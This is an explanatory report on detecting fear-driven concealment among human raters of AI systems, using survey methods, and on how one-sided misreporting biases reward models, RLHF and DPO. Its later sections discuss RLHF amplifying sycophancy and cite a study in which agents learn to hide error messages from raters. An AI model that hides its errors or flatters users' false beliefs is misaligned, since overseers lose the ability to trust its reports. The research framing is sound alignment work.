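Some raters may be afraid even in a careful set-up, and their scores do not show how many. Asking them directly is unreliable, because someone who was afraid to criticise a system may also be afraid to admit it. Survey researchers have developed methods that let people admit something without anyone knowing for certain who admitted it. Studies of political opinion and workplace harassment show what these methods can reveal and how they can fail, but do not measure how much criticism AI raters withhold.

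### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. They randomly assign people to a control group, which sees only ordinary statements, or a treatment group, which sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

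Suppose a collector surveys 400 raters. The control group agrees with an average of 2.10 out of four statements. The treatment group sees a fifth statement, "I have softened a bad rating", and agrees with an average of 2.55. The difference is 2.55 − 2.10 = 0.45, so an estimated 45% of raters have softened a bad rating. If only 20% admit this when asked directly, another 25% have apparently done it but would not say so.

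That estimate is very imprecise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the share of raters hiding something could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. The table shows how many people the collector would need for a more precise estimate.

| Margin of error | People needed for the list experiment | People needed for the direct question |
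|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 380 | 15 |
| ±10 points | 1,540 | 60 |
| ±5 points | 6,150 | 250 |

A margin of 10 points is usually enough to show whether there is a serious problem. A two-minute survey of 1,540 people at $9 an hour costs only about $460, but finding that many evaluators is difficult. With a red team of 40 people, the margin would be 62 points, which is too wide to be useful. The collector can roughly halve the number of people needed by giving everyone two different lists, adding the sensitive statement to one list for half of the people and to the other list for the rest.

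Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, describe the choice between direct and indirect questions as a trade-off between bias and variance. With 400 raters, the list experiment in the example is typically off by about 10 points by chance alone. A direct question would therefore be more accurate unless concealment biases its result by more than that.

A rater who agrees with all five statements reveals that she has softened a rating, so the ordinary statements should include some that few people would accept or reject together, such as "I like short answers" and "I like long answers."

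### What list experiments found in Russia and China

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used the method to check whether Russians were telling pollsters the truth about Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, people who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. Among those whose list also included Putin, the average was 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they supported him, so few people seemed to be lying.

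The team repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, when the Russian state had become more repressive. The list gave much lower figures than the direct question, and in some surveys it put Putin's support below 50%. But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, warn against taking these results at face value, because placebo lists about someone respondents had no reason to lie about, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro, also produced large gaps between the list and direct figures.

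| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from a list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% to 44% | 19 to 23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. They could not explain why it was worse after 2015, and saw no reason why the polling firm's switch from paper to tablets should matter. Random answering does not explain it either, because it pulls an estimate towards 50%, and the 2021 figure for Castro fell from 56% to well below 50%.

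If people undercounted Putin and Castro equally in June 2022, fear accounts for only 21 − 14 = 7 points of the gap for Putin. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, so there may have been no concealment. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they cannot be sure.

How the warning applies to people rating AI systems depends on the wording of the sensitive statement. If the statement is "I think this system is safe", raters will undercount their approval, which will look exactly like hidden criticism. If it is "I have softened a bad rating", they will undercount softening, so the true share may be higher than the estimated 45%. Careless answers could still push a low figure up towards 50%. The collector should therefore also run a placebo list, ideally with a statement whose true share is on record, such as "I have rated more than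 50 answers this week".

Surveys in China have found larger gaps than the 2015 Russian ones. *Making the List* describes two list experiments with online samples, by Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) and Robinson and Tannenberg (2019). They found that more people distrusted national leaders or lacked confidence in the central government than direct questions had suggested, by 28 and 25 percentage points respectively. *Making the List* also found consistent overreporting of trust and support for the regime. These results suggest concealment, but the gaps are not much larger than the 22 points for Castro in 2021. Without a placebo list, it is hard to say how much of such a gap comes from fear.

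A cheaper check uses existing surveys. *In Search of Self-Censorship* examined how often people skip questions asking them to assess their government. People in many authoritarian countries skip these questions no more often than people in democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that most citizens there fake their support. Skipping was more common in countries without electoral competition for the top office. A developer could similarly check whether raters skip questions about its own model more often than questions about a rival's. But a low skip rate would be weak evidence that raters are being candid, because a frightened rater can give a good score instead of skipping the question.

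### Randomised response and garbled answers

Randomised response uses chance to hide individual raters' answers. Each rater privately tosses a coin before answering whether she has ever softened a bad rating. If it lands heads, she says yes regardless of the truth, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody can tell why a particular rater said yes, but the collector can estimate the share of raters who have softened a rating. If that share is 45%, the share of yes answers should be 50% + (50% × 45%) = 72.5%. The collector doubles this and subtracts 100% to recover the 45%. With 400 raters, the margin of error is about 9 points, less than half that of the list experiment.

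The method fails if raters ignore the coin. Suppose a quarter of the raters who toss heads say no when they should say yes, because they worry about how a yes will look. The share of yes answers falls to 60%, and the calculation gives an estimate of 20%, the same as asking directly.

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that in theory randomised response is no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation, because the two are strategically equivalent. In practice it may be somewhat better, since they report that it worked better than expected in laboratory experiments, perhaps because some people just follow instructions.

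Chassang and Zehnder recommend hard garbling, in which software changes a random share of the no answers to yes before anyone sees them. Respondents can't skip the randomization, as they could if they were asked to flip a coin, and anyone whose recorded answer is yes can blame the software. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried this in phone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023).

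| What workers reported | Direct question | Increase with hard garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | About 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | About 7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | About 14% |

In a later summary of the study, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues add that building rapport with workers and removing information about their teams did not increase reporting. This suggests that a friendly interviewer and a partly anonymous form are poor substitutes for real deniability. But the results come from a single manufacturer, and the registration of a follow-up trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, describes the earlier study as the first test of the method outside a laboratory.

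An outside firm could use garbling to ask testers whether they had left a serious fault out of a report. Suppose 5% have done so, and the software changes 20% of the no answers to yes. Then 24% of the recorded answers are yes, but only about one in five of those is genuine, so a manager who saw the records could not fairly accuse anyone. The protection weakens as the behaviour becomes more common. If 45% of testers had left out a serious fault, about 80% of the recorded yes answers would be genuine.

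However, garbling also prevents anyone from acting on an individual answer. It can reveal that testers are hiding faults, but finding those faults requires a separate channel.

### Comparing a protected channel with an exposed one

The methods above only measure whether people admit to softening ratings. To measure how much they soften them, the collector can randomly assign raters to score the same outputs through either a protected channel, such as the outside firm's anonymous form, or an exposed one, such as the existing form, which shows the developer each rater's worker number. Using the existing form avoids putting anyone at greater risk than before.

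Suppose 200 raters using the exposed form give a model an average of 7.0 out of 10, and 200 using the protected form give it 6.1. The difference is 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 if the standard deviation is 2. Exposure has therefore raised the scores by about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

A lower score from the protected raters is not necessarily right, because anonymity also lets people be careless or spiteful. Including items with known answers in both channels can show whether the protected raters are less accurate. The comparison also misses any fear that the protected form doesn't remove. If raters suspect that the firm passes on their names, both groups will soften their scores and the difference will be close to zero.

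A small team can improve precision by having each tester use both channels, with each output randomly assigned to one channel. Comparing each tester's feedback across the two channels cancels out differences between strict and lenient testers.

| Method | Approximate sample | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| List experiment | 1,540 people for a margin of 10 points, plus a placebo list | People undercount items on a longer list |
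| Randomised response | 300 people for a margin of 10 points | Frightened people ignore the coin |
| Hard garbling | 150 people for a margin of 10 points | People may not believe that the software changes answers |
| Protected and exposed channels | 400 people for a margin of 0.4 on a ten-point scale | Raters may distrust the protected channel |

The sample sizes are based on 45% of raters having softened a rating and software changing 20% of the "no" answers. Randomised response and garbling appear to need far fewer respondents than a list experiment, but the extra precision is worthless if people don't follow or trust the procedure. When raters have a lot to lose, comparing channels is usually the best place to start, because it measures the scores the developer will use.

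### A laboratory game where the true preference is known

Outside the laboratory, nobody can check these estimates against what people privately think. Duffy and Lafky ran a conformity game with 288 students in 24 groups of twelve and assigned each player a preference, so they could see whenever a player chose against it. Players did so 9% to 11% of the time when conformity paid little, and 24% to 31% when it paid more.

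In two of the twelve groups with higher pay for conformity, almost all players kept choosing the old option even after everyone preferred the new one and would have earned more by switching together.

Six groups played under identical rules with high pay for conformity, but their share of false choices in the second half of the experiment ranged from 13% to 66%. If test teams vary as much, a collector cannot assume that one team conceals as much as another, even when both work for the same manager. Researchers could also use a game like this to test a survey method, by comparing the method's estimate with the known rate of false choices.

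### Searching old ratings for the effects of pressure

A developer may already hold millions of ratings that it cannot collect again under better conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to audit such data for the effects of a rater's mood, attention and self-control while she works. The paper suggests that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about violence for low pay, may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. It includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no results. The paper deals with strain rather than fear of an AI system, but fear could leave similar traces in the ratings.

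The paper describes the effect on a group's preferences as

*p̄* = *p*₀ + *f* × *δ*

where *p*₀ is the chance that an unstrained rater prefers a given answer, *f* is the share of ratings that strained raters give, and *δ* is the change that strain causes. If 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, perhaps from 50% to 53%.

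Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also be affected together, which would make their ratings less informative than those of the same number of independent raters. The paper gives an example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. They provide as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

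#### What an insider and an outsider can check

A developer with timestamps and rater codes can look for preferences that drift during a session or shift for many raters at once. It should then check whether the change disappears after controlling for prompt topic, model version and rating instructions. To look for effects of fear, the developer could list the dates when pressure on raters changed, such as the day the platform began showing worker numbers or dismissed a group of raters. A jump in approval on one of those dates would be suspicious, especially if raters scored the same saved outputs before and after it.

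Outsiders seldom have access to such records, so the paper proposes that they test the finished model instead. They would write 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and collect at least five answers to each prompt. They would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much it validates before suggesting help. If the hypothesis is right, strain will show up mainly in answers about trauma and loneliness, whereas a model that is simply warmer would be warmer on every topic.

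Even a clear pattern would not show that strained raters caused it, because a company may have designed its model to be comforting. The outside test is therefore mainly useful for deciding where to investigate. Establishing a cause would require the developer's records or an experiment that varies working conditions.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Some raters have no opinion to withhold. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

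Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets of AI ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those 136, the exchanges were exactly the same. The researchers sorted these 44 cases by the most likely explanation for the difference.

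| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A simple reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

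The table covers only cases where the scores already disagreed, so it does not show that most ratings reflect no opinion. The researchers also sorted the cases using their own judgement of what each exchange could plausibly mean to someone.

Wording caused large differences in the other dataset, PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across pairs of equivalent prompts, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

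Raters who were less consistent than the median scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others did. This is why removing the most inconsistent raters could flip 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. A collector who sees unusually lenient ratings might suspect that the raters are afraid when they are actually indifferent. Random answers alone could produce some of this leniency, because they average about 50, which is too low if most of the prompts are clearly harmful.

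Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model. They found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by recruiting a particular type of person.

### Telling concealment from the absence of an opinion

A rater who hides her opinion should score differently when she feels safe, while the scores of a rater with no opinion should vary from one occasion to the next. The collector can test for both by having people score the same outputs twice in an exposed channel and twice in a protected one. The repeats should come weeks apart and among many other outputs, so that raters don't remember their earlier scores. The scores below are hypothetical.

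| Exposed channel | Protected channel | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 3 and 4 | She is concealing criticism |
| 8 and 3 | 4 and 9 | She has no settled opinion |
| 8 and 8 | 3 and 9 | She has no settled opinion but feels pressure to approve |
| 8 and 8 | 8 and 7 | She approves sincerely, or does not trust the protected channel |

Checking consistency only in the exposed channel would miss the rater in the third row. Four scores are too few to judge an individual rater, so the collector should look at how common each pattern is across many raters and outputs.

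A "no opinion" button can also help, but a frightened rater may press it to avoid giving a low score. The collector should compare how often people press it in each channel. People probably mean it if the rates are about equal, but if they press it much more often when the developer can see their names, some of them are hiding criticism.

The collector can ask evaluators who give low scores what was wrong. An evaluator who was hiding criticism can usually name a specific fault once she feels safe, while one without an opinion is more likely to give a vague reason or a different reason each time.

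The fourth row is the hardest to interpret. Comparing what raters do with what they report may reveal which of them still don't feel safe. For instance, a rater might give an assistant top marks but never use it for their own work. If raters use it constantly, their approval is probably sincere, though it may still come from dependence.

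## Training a model on ratings that may be false

A developer that suspects its raters of softening their scores must decide whether to train a model on those scores. Reward models tolerate random mistakes surprisingly well but not errors that always favour the same kind of output, because the ratings alone provide no way to distinguish those errors from real differences in quality.

### How comparisons become rewards

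Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that explains each comparison by the gap between two hidden scores, called rewards. The chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

where *r* is the reward and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. If the rewards are equal, A wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. The formula also works backwards: an output that wins with probability *P* must have a reward gap of ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)), known as the log-odds. The developer never observes the rewards, so it trains the reward model to find the ones that make the recorded choices most likely.

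Suppose raters are afraid to mark down any output that vouches for the safety of the developer's products. Let *g* be 1 for outputs that do this and 0 for all others, and let *θ* be the strength of the pressure. The chance that A wins is now

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−([*r*(A) + *θg*(A)] − [*r*(B) + *θg*(B)])))

Each square bracket depends only on the output, so it has the same form as an ordinary reward. The reward model fits the whole bracket, including the part due to fear, as if it measured quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) make the general point in *Alignment Tampering* that comparisons show which response is better but not why.

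Methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), have the same problem. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias under DPO into a part shared by all raters and a part particular to that rater. The trained model can absorb the shared part as reward, but not the individual part, because it has no information about who gave which rating. Pressure that affects every rater equally is therefore the hardest kind to notice, and raters who all work for the same developer may well be under such pressure.

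### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose that 30% of raters privately prefer output A and 70% prefer output B. If 40% of all labels flip at random, A keeps 60% of its supporters' votes and gains 40% of B's, so it wins 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of comparisons and B still ranks higher. If instead only B's supporters misreport, and 40% of them choose A, then A wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of comparisons and ranks higher.

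| | Honest ratings | Random flips | One-sided misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 0% | 40% | 28% |
| Comparisons that A wins | 30% | 46% | 58% |
| Reward gap in A's favour | −0.85 | −0.16 | 0.32 |

Here, one-sided misreporting can reverse the order of A and B with fewer false labels than random flips would need. Random flips can't reverse it if fewer than half of the labels flip, but one-sided misreporting does so once 0.3 + 0.7*f* exceeds 0.5, where *f* is the share of B's supporters who report A. This happens when *f* passes about 29%, at which point one in five of all labels is false.

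The threshold is lower when opinion is more evenly divided. If 45% of raters privately prefer A, 9% of the others need to misreport for A to reach half of the ratings, compared with 44% if only 10% prefer A. Kuran's model also predicts the most falsification in close comparisons, where preferences are mild.

Collecting more ratings corrects random errors but makes one-sided errors worse. The table shows the chance that most labels favour A, the output that most raters privately think is worse.

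| Ratings of this pair | Random flips | One-sided misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | Over 99.9% |

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested random label errors with 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had a different label from the noise-free version. The relationship that held for clean labels also held for the noisy ones, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that additional samples let the noise average out. One-sided errors don't average out, because there are no opposite errors to cancel them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that a systematic bias can survive aggregation, in response to the objection that the scale of RLHF would dilute the influence of a few strained raters. Extra ratings dilute the bias only if they come from people who are not under the same strain.

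### How optimisation magnifies the error

A reward gap of 0.32 looks small, but the next stage of training enlarges it. Optimisation weighs the rewards against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is a coefficient, *β*, multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the standard result for the best possible model under this penalty:

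new probability of *y* ∝ starting probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ *β*)

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B shows that training multiplies the odds of A by exp(gap ÷ *β*). If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and *β* is 0.1, the odds after training are exp(3.2), or about 25 to 1 in favour of A. The trained model therefore produces A 96% of the time, although raters reported preferring it 58% of the time.

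Honest ratings would have given odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of B. Random flips would have cut these odds sharply, to 5 to 1, but the model would still have produced B more often than A. With a stronger penalty (*β* = 1), the misreported ratings would have led the model to produce A only 58% of the time, so a modest distortion in the ratings creates a strong tendency towards A only when the penalty is weak. These figures are for the theoretical optimum, which real training may not reach.

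The result also depends on how often the starting model produces A. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises this to about 20%. The rate stays at zero if the starting model never produces A.

### Why the usual accuracy check misses the damage

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training, and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer raters preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted labels to see whether this check would detect the corruption.

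The experiment used a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested the models on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels.

The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy fell only slightly at first, and for the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half swapped, which makes the labels uninformative, it fell by only 17.4 points because it had not been very high to begin with. The dataset already contained an estimated 10% to 15% of noise, so the true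 share of wrong labels was higher than these figures suggest.

Accuracy doesn't reflect the damage because it measures only which response scores higher. In the example of A and B, random flips shrink B's lead from 0.85 to 0.16, but B still scores higher, so the reward model's accuracy on that pair doesn't change. Optimisation also depends on the size of the lead, so the odds fall from 4,800:1 to 5:1.

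#### What random swaps leave out

Wu swapped labels at random, so the range of one-sixth to one-third does not show how much one-sided misreporting a reward model can tolerate. Wu also tested on unswapped labels, whereas a developer whose raters are afraid would normally take its test labels from the same raters. In the one-sided example, a reward model that correctly ranks B higher would agree with 42% of those labels, so it would score lower on accuracy than a model that wrongly ranks A higher, which would agree with 58%.

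One of Wu's variations is closer to what pressure might do. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps, instead of choosing labels at random. This nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If raters mainly misreport close comparisons, as Kuran's model suggests, their false labels may do more harm than the same number of random ones. But these swaps did not favour any particular kind of output.

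Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with an undamaged reward model. With half of the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The damaged model ranked answers partly by length.

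#### Checks that look at the suspected feature

A developer can look for the damage more directly by writing pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, such as whether they vouch for the developer's products, and comparing their rewards. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs like these to study features such as excessive length, and found that the model's preference conflicted with that of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. Comparing a model's preferences with human ratings would reveal pressure only if the ratings came from a protected channel. Otherwise, a reward model that agreed perfectly with frightened raters would seem unbiased.

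Asking raters to explain their old ratings is less reliable. Wu had 50 crowd workers each compare 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They pointed out the switch in only 9% of cases. In another 21%, they gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a rating reflected the rater's opinion, even when the rater was under no pressure.

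### When training makes a model more agreeable

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, is the best-studied bias that passes from ratings into a model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out exactly when training increases it. Their first result holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks, so it also applies to features that raters are afraid to criticise.

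When a user states a false belief in a prompt, the starting model's possible answers can be divided into those that agree and those that correct the user. Optimisation makes agreement more common if and only if the average of exp(*r* ÷ *β*) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones, where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty is strong, the model changes little, and agreement becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of correction, and only then.

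The two conditions can conflict. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.5 and the other 1% have a reward of 1. With a *β* of 1, training makes agreement less common. With a *β* of 0.1, the rare high-scoring answers outweigh the rest, and a model that was equally likely to agree or correct before training ends up agreeing about 220 times as often as it corrects. Checking average rewards is therefore not enough if the developer plans to optimise hard.

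#### From the raters to the reward

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the raters. The gap can come only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds in these comparisons favour agreement.

The type of answer with the higher average reward can still lose most comparisons. Suppose there are ten equally common mixed pairs. In nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, for log-odds of 0.41 each. In the tenth, only 1% do, for log-odds of −4.6. The average is about −0.09, so correction has the higher average reward despite losing nine times out of ten. A few pairs in which raters honestly and overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer can thus outweigh many in which they mildly favor it. If fear keeps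 some of the tenth pair's raters from rejecting the agreeing answer, so that 10% choose it, the pair's log-odds rise to −2.2 and the average becomes positive.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice by adding a user's wrong opinion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Answers that agreed received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from a larger set, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

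The experiment gives stronger evidence that rewards shape the model's behaviour than that raters' biases shape the rewards. It did not measure those biases, and a reward model can give agreement higher scores for other reasons, such as a poor fit to the data. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because she is likely to hold the belief expressed in it. They have not tested this. If they are right, it would apply to thumbs-up data from ordinary users, including those who depend on the system, because they rate answers to their own prompts.

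#### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common than it was in the starting model, and prove that this penalty changes the rest of the trained model's behaviour as little as possible.

If A is the agreeing answer in the earlier example, the penalty is 0.32, which cancels its whole reward gap and returns the odds to 1 to 1. The penalty stops the false ratings from pushing the model towards A, but it cannot recover the 4,800 to 1 preference for B that honest ratings would have taught.

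The penalty also requires a detector for answers that agree with the user, and the developer must know which beliefs are false. Both requirements are easier to meet for trivia questions than for advice about a marriage. Agreement can be implicit, and training may lead the model to use phrasings that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test how much of the usual benefit of training would remain with the penalty.

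#### Raters who cannot see everything

An earlier theoretical paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), reaches a similar result for honest raters who see only part of what an agent did. In its example, an agent installing software can hide its error messages. If raters take a clean log as a good sign, training rewards the hiding. Training can also reward the agent for wasting effort on proving that it did well. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of what raters believe, several reward functions sometimes fit the ratings equally well, including some that would be unsafe to optimise.

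### What a remedy has to add

The same ambiguity affects raters under pressure. A 58% win rate for A could mean that 58% of raters honestly prefer it, or that 30% do and 40% of the rest falsely say they do. Collecting a million more ratings would make the 58% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, that researchers cannot identify hidden groups of raters with different tastes from comparisons between two answers and need rankings of three or more. Rankings would not help here if raters falsified them too.

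Each remedy therefore needs information from outside the exposed ratings, such as a measure of the pressure on raters, some ratings from a protected channel, a known error rate, or a record of what happened after people followed the model's advice.

#### Modelling the pressure

A developer that records the conditions of each rating can add pressure to the formula as a variable equal to 1 in the exposed channel and 0 in the protected one. In the example, A's log-odds are −0.85 in the protected ratings and 0.32 in the exposed ones, so pressure adds 1.17. The developer can subtract 1.17 from the log-odds of other exposed comparisons between the same two kinds of output and train on the adjusted values.

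This assumes that pressure adds the same amount to every comparison, which may be false. If 40% of dissenters again misreport, but only 5% of raters privately prefer A, then A wins 43% of the exposed comparisons. Subtracting 1.17 from the log-odds gives an estimate of 19% instead of 5%. The order is right, but the model would greatly underestimate the raters' objection to A.

The developer could instead model the misreporting. If a share *f* of dissenters report A, and A wins a share *q* of comparisons, then the share of evaluators who privately prefer A is (*q* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*). With *q* at 58% and *f* at 40%, this gives 30%. But the result depends heavily on *f*. If *f* is only 10%, the formula gives 53%, and A still wins. Surveys that estimate concealment can suggest a value for *f*, but many count the people who have ever softened a rating, not the share of ratings they softened.

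If nobody records the conditions under which raters gave their ratings, training averages over those conditions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that this average gives too little weight to strong preferences. In one of its examples, the trained model neglects a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of student aid. Training could likewise give too little weight to a few raters who feel safe enough to report a dangerous fault.

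#### Giving protected ratings more weight

Pooling protected ratings with exposed ones helps less than one might expect. Suppose a developer has 9,000 exposed ratings, of which A wins 58%, and 1,000 protected ratings, of which A wins 30%. A wins 55% of the combined set. Each protected rating would have to count for more than 3.6 exposed ones for B to come out ahead, and the result would still understate B's lead.

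*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes subtracting the bias instead of diluting it. The method assumes a large set of cheap, biased labels and a small set of comparisons that each have both a biased label and a trusted one. On the small set, the developer measures how far the biased labels shift the training objective from its value under the trusted labels, then subtracts that shift from the objective calculated on the large set. In the example, the biased labels put support for A at 58%, the small set shows that they overstate it by 28 points, and the corrected figure is 30%.

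In the study, the less trusted labels came from an AI judge, which can relabel any comparison in seconds. Applying the method to frightened raters would require both exposed and protected ratings of the same outputs. The method also assumes that the trusted labels are accurate and that the small set resembles the large one, or that the developer can adjust for any differences. For example, a small set of cooking questions could not be used to detect raters' fear of criticising the developer.

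*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, except in a special case, methods that remove bias completely have a minimum error that depends on the number of trusted labels, and adding more cheap labels cannot reduce it. If 400 raters each give an exposed and a protected judgement, the estimated difference of 28 points has a margin of error of about 4 points. Ten million more exposed ratings would not narrow that margin, but 1,200 more raters giving both judgements would halve it.

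The paper's own method accepts some bias in return for a smaller random error. It gives the trusted labels a weight of roughly *B*² ÷ (*B*² + *V*), where *B* is the bias of the cheap labels (here, the exposed ratings) and *V* is the square of the random error in the trusted labels. If that random error is 2 points, a bias of 28 points gives the trusted labels a weight of 99.5%, and a bias of 2 points gives them 50%. The method therefore suits a developer whose exposed ratings turn out to be nearly honest, but it offers little when the pressure is strong, because it then relies almost entirely on the trusted labels.

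An AI judge is a doubtful source of trusted labels. Xia and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour longer answers and models similar to themselves. They can also change their verdicts when challenged. Wu told 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, and the median model changed its verdict 91% of the time. A developer can avoid this particular problem by never arguing with the judge.

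#### Noise-robust losses

A loss is the quantity that training minimizes. Several research groups have designed losses that tolerate wrong labels, but most were designed for a different kind of error from the kind fear causes, so they may not correct for it.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label flips with the same known probability *ε*, which is below one-half. Their loss function adds weight to the recorded label and subtracts some for its opposite, so that the flips cancel out on average. This replaces A's observed share *q* with (*q* − *ε*) ÷ (1 − 2*ε*). For the random flips in the example, the correction recovers the true share, (0.46 − 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 30%. For one-sided misreporting, it increases the error. With *ε* still at 0.4, the corrected share is (0.58 − 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 90%, because the method is designed for noise that shrinks a true majority and so enlarges the false one.

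In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing *ε* by testing different values on held-out data. These tests would not reveal the mistake if the held-out labels came from the same frightened raters.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the flip rate vary from one comparison to the next and estimates it from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and the rewards the model currently gives them. This is more realistic for tired raters, who make more mistakes on long, difficult texts. But within each comparison, the flip rate is the same in both directions. The method could reproduce the example by giving that comparison a flip rate of 70%, but a flip rate of zero and an honest majority for A would fit the ratings equally well.

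*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows for asymmetric noise, where the error rate depends on whether the rater truly prefers the first or the second answer in the pair. Shuffling the order of the answers turns this into ordinary random noise, which the paper's loss function can handle. But a rater who is afraid to criticise a certain kind of output is afraid to do so in either position, so shuffling does not remove the resulting error.

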